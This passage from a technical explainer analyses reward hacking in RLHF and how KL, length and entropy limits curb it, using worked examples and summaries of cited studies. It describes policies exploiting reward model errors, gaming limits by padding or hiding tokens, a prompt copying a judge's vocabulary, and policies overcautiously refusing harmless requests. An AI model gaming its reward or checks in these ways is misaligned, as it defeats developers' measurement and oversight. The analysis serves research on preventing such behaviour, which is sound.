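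Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the exploits already found. A policy trained on the new reward model improved and then declined as before, and most of its exploits were new. A list of known exploits is therefore unlikely to stay complete, whether a developer uses it to cap part of the reward or to retrain the reward model.

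Dynalize uses penalties with a fixed weight, so it has the scaling problem described earlier. A limit might suit some of these habits better, because a reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless unless most replies begin that way. A developer could allow the habit in at most 5% of replies, with a multiplier for each entry on the list, but Baldo and colleagues did not test this.

### Evidence that the optimiser does not touch

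Each of these methods used evidence from outside the reward model to choose what to restrict, whether text metrics, a gold reward model, labelled examples of hacking or another language model's judgement. Any limit meant to prevent reward hacking, including one on KL divergence, length or diversity, needs such evidence. The proxy reward can't provide this evidence because it rises both before and after the proxy point.

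No source of evidence measures true quality perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calls the true reward an idealisation and recommends stating what an independent evaluation measures. The main sources differ in cost and in how they fail.

| Evidence | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | people's time for every new set of responses | raters disagree, or share the preferences that misled the reward model |
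| A stronger judge model | computation for every response | the judge and the reward model overrate the same responses |
| Held-out tests | writing and checking the tests, which are then cheap to reuse | the tests omit important qualities or contain wrong answers |

Human ratings are the most direct evidence of what people want, but detecting a modest decline takes many ratings. When Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o in place of human raters, a policy trained with PPO won 50.8% of comparisons with the starting model at step 79 and 46.8% at step 158. Measuring a difference of four percentage points with a standard error of two points takes about 1,250 comparisons per checkpoint, or 12,500 for ten checkpoints. Expert raters can also disagree with each other, as in a study cited by Baldo and colleagues in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating model responses, even with a shared rubric.

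A judge model can rate that many responses much more easily, but a high rating may reflect the judge's own preferences. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied the judge's favoured vocabulary, and a separate measure showed that the system's precision at identifying defects had not improved. A judge from a different model family helps, but it may still share errors with the reward model if both learned from similar preferences.

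Held-out tests work well for tasks with checkable results, such as code, but cover much less of what matters in a counselling reply. They can also be wrong. In another incident that Wahi describes, corrupted labels led an optimiser to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt.

Choosing a limit is a mild form of optimisation. Suppose a developer compares ten equally good limits, using 1,250 comparisons for each. Each win rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the apparent winner will look about 2.2 points better than it is, on average. The Nelder–Mead search has the same weakness, because its reported result is the same evaluation score used to select the thresholds. The risk is much smaller than in training, since the developer adjusts one or two numbers rather than billions of weights, but the final policy still needs a test on fresh data.

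The limit doesn't have to be exact if quality changes slowly near its peak. In the five-response example, any target between 1.13 and 1.39 gives a true reward within about 0.01 points of the maximum. A developer could use a judge model to find the approximate peak, then pay for human ratings of only two or three policies near it.

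## Combining constraints and what they cost in reward

A developer can limit divergence, length and diversity together. Each limit addresses a different symptom, and adding one can lower the highest proxy reward the policy can reach but cannot raise it. Whether another limit raises the true reward depends on the limits already in place.

### Which fault each limit catches

In the five-response example, the reward model overrates two responses, the padded answer C and the exploit E. Suppose a developer starts with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ and adds a length penalty of 0.5 points per 100 tokens. The scores of A to E become 0.5, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and 4.5. Multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponentials of these scores gives 0.495, 0.298, 0.200, 0.200 and 0.090. Dividing each by their total, 1.283, gives the second row of the table.

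The objective in the last row has no reference model and includes an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 2. Each response then has a weight of $e^{r/2}$, however rare it was before training. The weights are 1.65, 1.65, 2.72, 1 and 20.1.

| Restriction | Padded C | Poor D | Exploit E | Mean length | Entropy (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 42% | 8% | 11.4% | 249 | 1.45 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
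| $\beta = 1$ and length price | 16% | 16% | 7.0% | 162 | 1.47 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 2$ | 32% | 18% | 1.2% | 199 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| $\beta = 2$ and length price | 18% | 23% | 0.9% | 157 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Entropy bonus only | 10% | 4% | 74.1% | 279 | 0.92 | 4.77 | −0.54 |

The length penalty removes most of the padding but has much less effect on the exploit, which loses only 1.5 of its 6 points. Doubling the KL penalty nearly eliminates the exploit but still leaves C at 32%. With the entropy bonus alone, the policy keeps two-thirds of the reference model's entropy of 1.37 nats but gives the exploit 74% of the time. In this example, a length limit reduces padding, a KL limit suppresses the rare exploit, and an entropy floor prevents neither, only stopping the policy from settling on a single response.

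The same length penalty raises true reward at $\beta = 1$ but slightly lowers it at $\beta = 2$. There, the stronger KL penalty has already nearly eliminated the exploit, so the length penalty mainly removes padded answers (C). About two-thirds of C's lost share goes to the correct answers A and B, and the rest goes to D. Replacing C with A or B gains 0.2 points of true reward, but replacing it with D loses 0.8, so the losses outweigh the gains.

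These results also depend on where the reward model's errors lie. Wahi gives an example in which the starting model produces a worthless output half the time and the proxy scores that output highest. A policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the starting model, so a KL limit would have to be very tight to help. Optimising this proxy lowers the true reward from the start.

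### How limits affect each other

Shorter responses tend to have lower KL divergence, because a response's divergence adds up over its tokens. In the five-response example, limiting the mean length to 200 tokens at $\beta = 1$ lowers the divergence from 0.64 to 0.41 nats. If the developer uses a KL limit instead of a fixed penalty, the policy can use this reduction to diverge more in other ways.

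| Restrictions | KL (nats) | Exploit E | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.91 | 100% | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| Length limit of 200 tokens | 3.36 | 50% | 3.50 | 0.00 |
| KL limit of 0.64 nats | 0.64 | 11.4% | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| Length limit and KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ | 0.41 | 9.4% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Length limit and KL limit of 0.64 nats | 0.64 | 14.1% | 1.83 | 0.56 |

With both a KL limit and a length limit, the policy pads fewer answers and uses the spare divergence to produce the exploit more often. The true reward is then lower than with the KL limit alone, so a developer who adds a length limit may also need to tighten the KL limit.

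The table also shows that the limits' effects on proxy reward are not additive. The length limit lowers proxy reward by 2.50 points on its own, but by 0.07 when the KL limit is already in place. The KL limit lowers it by 4.10 points on its own and by 1.67 when the length limit is already in place. The claim that the length limit barely lowers reward is therefore true only for a particular set of other limits.

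An entropy floor can push the policy towards the reference model or away from it. The definitions of KL divergence and entropy give

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] - H(\pi).$$

The first term is large when the policy gives responses that the reference model rarely gives. When a policy has collapsed onto the exploit, raising its entropy makes it give other responses that are more common under the reference model. The KL divergence from the reference model is 6.91 nats for the policy that always gives E and 4.58 nats for the one with the entropy bonus.

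The effect reverses when the policy is already varied. The entropy over five responses is at most 1.61 nats, and a policy can approach that only by making rare responses about as likely as the others. Adding an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 to the KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ raises the entropy from 1.45 to 1.57 nats, but it also raises the exploit's share from 11.4% to 15.7% and lowers the true reward from 0.60 to 0.49. QEMPO-KL combines the same two terms, so it has the same weakness when the reward model overrates a rare response.

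Limits that are reasonable separately can also be impossible to meet together. The policy can meet a KL limit of 0.1 nats by matching the reference model, and it can meet a limit of 100 tokens on mean length by always giving A. It cannot meet both limits at once, because the reference model averages 158 tokens and the closest policy to it that averages 100 is 0.18 nats away. The multipliers would then keep growing, as they do for any limit that the policy cannot meet.

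A policy can miss a target even when the limits are compatible. Girgis and colleagues trained a driving model to obey three safety rules at once, and it missed two of its three targets. The rules may conflict, but too little training or a weak optimiser could also explain the misses. One check is to switch off the reward and train for a while only to reduce violations. If the policy then meets every limit, the limits are compatible and the difficulty lies in how training balances them against the reward. If it still misses any, the question remains open.

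### Idle limits and what their multipliers show

A limit has no effect when the policy would stay within it anyway, and its multiplier then falls to zero. At $\beta = 2$, the mean length is 199 tokens without a length penalty, so a limit of 200 has no effect. If the developer weakens the KL penalty to $\beta = 1$, the mean length without a length penalty rises to 249 tokens, and the multiplier on the same limit has to rise to 0.0026.

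In real training, a nearly idle limit rarely has a multiplier of exactly zero. With 512 responses in a batch, the measured mean length at $\beta = 2$ varies by about 6 tokens from batch to batch, so many batches would exceed 200 tokens by chance and raise the multiplier a little. The multiplier's average over many steps is more informative than its latest value.

Multipliers can help a developer decide which limit to relax, because each one measures how much reward changes with a small change in its limit. They are unreliable for this when two limits restrict nearly the same thing, such as mean length and mean compute. Only the limits' combined effect on reward is then determined, and training may divide it between the two multipliers in any proportion. Both multipliers can be positive even when removing either limit alone would change nothing. Retraining without one limit measures its effect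 on reward more reliably but requires another run.

### Comparing methods at matched levels

In the first table, adding a length penalty raises the true reward from 0.60 to 0.67, but only because the starting policy was over-optimised. The length penalty also lowers the divergence from 0.64 to 0.29 nats. Raising $\beta$ to 1.25 without a length penalty gives the same divergence, a true reward of 0.71 and an exploit rate of 4.8%, so at equal divergence the length penalty makes the policy worse. At an equal mean length of 162 tokens, a KL penalty alone (with $\beta$ about 18) also gives a true reward of 0.67.

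To make this comparison, a developer can save checkpoints throughout each run and measure their divergence, output length and diversity, along with their quality as scored by an evaluator not used in training. Plotting quality against each of the other three measures lets the developer compare methods at the same divergence, length or diversity. Comparing only the final checkpoints confuses how good a method is with how far it moved the policy in the allotted steps. It also penalises a method for a late decline that early stopping would have prevented.

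Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, apply this idea to image generation. Their method trains an image model first on a few of its denoising steps, then on more. During sampling, it drops unpromising images before they are finished and branches promising ones. The reward is CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. For diversity, they use a version of the Inception Score, which is high when each image is distinctive and the set is varied.

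One comparison measures diversity at a fixed reward of 0.38, and reward at a fixed diversity of 1.285. All three methods in the table include a KL penalty.

| Method | Diversity at a reward of 0.38 | Reward at a diversity of 1.285 |
|---|---|---|
| DPOK | 1.2855 | 0.3582 |
| B²-DiffuRL | 1.2784 | 0.3646 |
| iADD | 1.3002 | 0.3800 |

iADD comes out ahead in both columns, but the numbers do not fit together well. If DPOK has a diversity of 1.2855 at a reward of 0.38, its reward at a diversity of 1.285 should also be close to 0.38, not 0.358. Noisy curves or a mixture of checkpoints might explain the discrepancy. The protocol is better evidence than end-of-training scores would be, but this table is a shaky application of it.

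For their main results, Neupane and colleagues instead report each method at the checkpoint with the best balance of reward and diversity, so the methods can differ on both. This does not matter when one method scores higher on both measures. For prompts about animals, iADD combined with GRPO had a reward of 0.413 and a diversity of 1.294, compared with 0.389 and 1.275 for DanceGRPO, another image method based on GRPO. Plain iADD had a lower reward than DanceGRPO (0.383) but a higher diversity (1.304), so those two results alone do not settle which is better.

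Two methods with equal CLIPScores have the same proxy reward, but their true rewards could differ if one produces more images that actually match the prompt. Neupane and colleagues point out that, for the prompt "chicken playing chess", CLIP may give a high score to an image of cooked chicken beside a chessboard.

Their test on furniture layouts comes closer to measuring quality at equal proxy reward. They trained models to place a television stand facing a bed, stopped each method at the same mean reward, and measured the share of objects that overlapped, which the reward ignored. The share was 53.9% before training, 59.2% with iADD, 63.4% with DDPO (an earlier reinforcement learning method for image models) and 64.1% with B²-DiffuRL. All three methods increased overlap, iADD by the least.

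Methods that reach the same reward can also use different amounts of compute. To reach a CLIPScore of 0.388, iADD needed 7.43 GPU hours and DDPO needed 2.55. A developer with a fixed computing budget might prefer to compare methods at equal compute.

Matching divergence doesn't equalise the risk of reward hacking either, because the risk depends on which outputs gain probability as well as on how far the policy moves. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, of which the proxy rewards only the second. A policy that gives the first output 70% of the time and splits the rest equally is 0.280 nats from the starting model and has a mean proxy reward of 0.15. A policy that raises the second output to 40% and leaves the first at one third is only 0.013 nats away but exploits the proxy's error more, with a mean proxy reward of 0.40.

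### KL and length penalties on the same reward models

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested PPO with a KL penalty and PPO with a length penalty on the same four language models, using the same reward model within each setting. The paper also presented their own method, EPPO, which penalises changes in energy loss. Energy loss is the difference between the total size of the numbers entering the network's final layer and the total size of those leaving it. In their experiments, it rose during training and was especially high for responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking.

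Each policy trained for one epoch with responses of up to 512 tokens. For the KL penalty, they chose the best of five weights between 0.0001 and 0.5. The length penalty changes the reward for a response of $L$ tokens to

$$r + \Big(1 - \frac{L}{N}\Big)\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is a running average of the standard deviation of the rewards and $N$ is 250 for dialogue and 100 for summaries. In dialogue, each extra 100 tokens therefore costs $0.4\sigma$. This price adjusts to the reward model's scale, which a fixed number of points would not, but it is still a penalty with no stated limit.

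GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with EPPO's. It did not compare the KL and length penalties directly, but their scores against EPPO allow an indirect comparison. Each cell in the table gives the KL penalty's score, then the length penalty's, as a percentage with ties counted as half a win.

| Model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
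| Llama3-8B | 26 / 20 | 37.5 / 33 | 34.5 / 29 | 30.5 / 38 |
| Llama2-7B | 36.5 / 33 | 32.5 / 43 | 42.5 / 35.5 | 31 / 34 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 / 39 | 49 / 39.5 | 40 / 37 | 36 / 38 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 26.5 / 22 | 38.5 / 32 | 35 / 31.5 | 32 / 35 |

The KL penalty beat the length penalty in 11 of the 12 dialogue comparisons but lost to it on summaries with all four models. Both generally beat unpenalised PPO, which with Llama3-8B scored 22% on AlpacaFarm and 23.5% on summaries. For that model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two human annotators ranked the two penalties in the same order as GPT-4 on both tasks.

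The pattern fits the faults that Miao and colleagues describe. Hacked summaries were mostly too long or repeated the original post, which a length penalty addresses directly. In dialogue, the policies also became overcautious and refused harmless requests, which a length penalty may not prevent because a refusal can be short. The judge's instructions may also have contributed, since they described a good summary to GPT-4 as concise.

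During training on dialogue, the policy with the length penalty improved and then declined, while the one with the KL penalty stayed stable but gained less. Using an earlier checkpoint of the length-penalty policy might therefore have reduced how far it fell behind. The comparison also doesn't match the policies for divergence or length, so it doesn't show whether the difference comes from the kind of penalty or its strength.

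EPPO beat both penalties in every cell, but its developers had an interest in that result and tried eight weights for EPPO. They reported only one setting per task for the length penalty, so it may have been tuned the least of the three. The KL penalty's performance clearly depended on its weight. On AlpacaFarm with Llama3-8B, its score against EPPO ranged from 25.5% at a weight of 0.0001 to 34.5% at 0.01, and for summaries the best weight was 0.1.

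A related paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), gives an idea of how a KL penalty helps or hurts on different prompts. It compares policies trained on an ordinary reward model, with and without the penalty, against a policy trained on the paper's own reward model. The table again counts each tie as half a win.

| Model | Helpfulness, no KL penalty | Helpfulness, KL penalty | Harmlessness, no KL penalty | Harmlessness, KL penalty |
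|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28% | 23% | 22% | 47% |
| Llama3-8B | 40% | 25% | 19% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 17% | 19% | 20% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 26% | 18% | 54% |

The penalty more than doubled every score on harmlessness prompts. On helpfulness prompts, it helped two models slightly and hurt the other two, with Llama3-8B's score falling by 15 percentage points. The training prompts were about half of each kind, so an average over all of them would have hidden this loss. GPT-4 was again the judge, and divergence and length were again not held equal.

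### Gaming a limit

A policy can exploit a badly chosen limit much as it exploits a reward model. Training favours whatever meets the limit with the least loss of proxy reward, which may not be what the developer intended. In the five-response example, the length penalty at $\beta = 1$ nearly doubles the share of D, because D is a short, poor answer that offsets the tokens of a long one.

Lamb and colleagues' agents responded to a tight limit on steps by packing more software calls into each step, so a limit on steps does not limit calls. If the developer had set the limit to protect the software from too many requests, the agents could have stayed within it and still sent too many.

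Wahi describes similar gaps in limits on automatic prompt revision, where a program repeatedly edits a model's instructions to raise a score. A cap on the number of edits doesn't limit how much text changes, because one edit can replace a large block. A cap on each round still lets small changes accumulate over many rounds. Even a one-line change can alter the model's behaviour a great deal. Wahi presents these as ways such caps could fail and doesn't report cases in which they did.

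What a limit guarantees extends only to the quantity it controls. Wahi derives one such guarantee for KL divergence. If the reward model's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, training can inflate the mean proxy reward relative to the true reward by at most

$$M\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}.$$

In the five-response example, the errors range from 0 to 7, so a KL limit of 0.64 nats allows at most 3.96 points of extra inflation. The actual extra inflation is 1.05 points. A limit on length gives no comparable guarantee, because a short response can be as overrated as a long one.

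The best argument against the worry about gaming is that a limit gives the policy no incentive to do more than meet it. A policy rewarded for brevity can always increase its reward by shortening its answers, even when they are already too short to be useful. Under a limit of 200 tokens, a policy whose answers average 150 gains nothing by shortening them once the multiplier has fallen to zero. Some implementations keep a bonus for short answers while the multiplier is positive, which LACONIC avoids by penalising only the length above the limit.

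The reply is less convincing for a limit that binds. In the five-response example with $\beta = 1$, the multiplier for the 200-token limit is 0.0026, so hiding 100 tokens from the count would gain a response 0.26 points and make it about 30% more likely relative to the others. The incentive to evade a limit grows with its multiplier. A developer with limited time for inspection should therefore start with the limits that have the highest multipliers, and check real responses to see whether the policy is serving the purpose of each limit as well as meeting its number.
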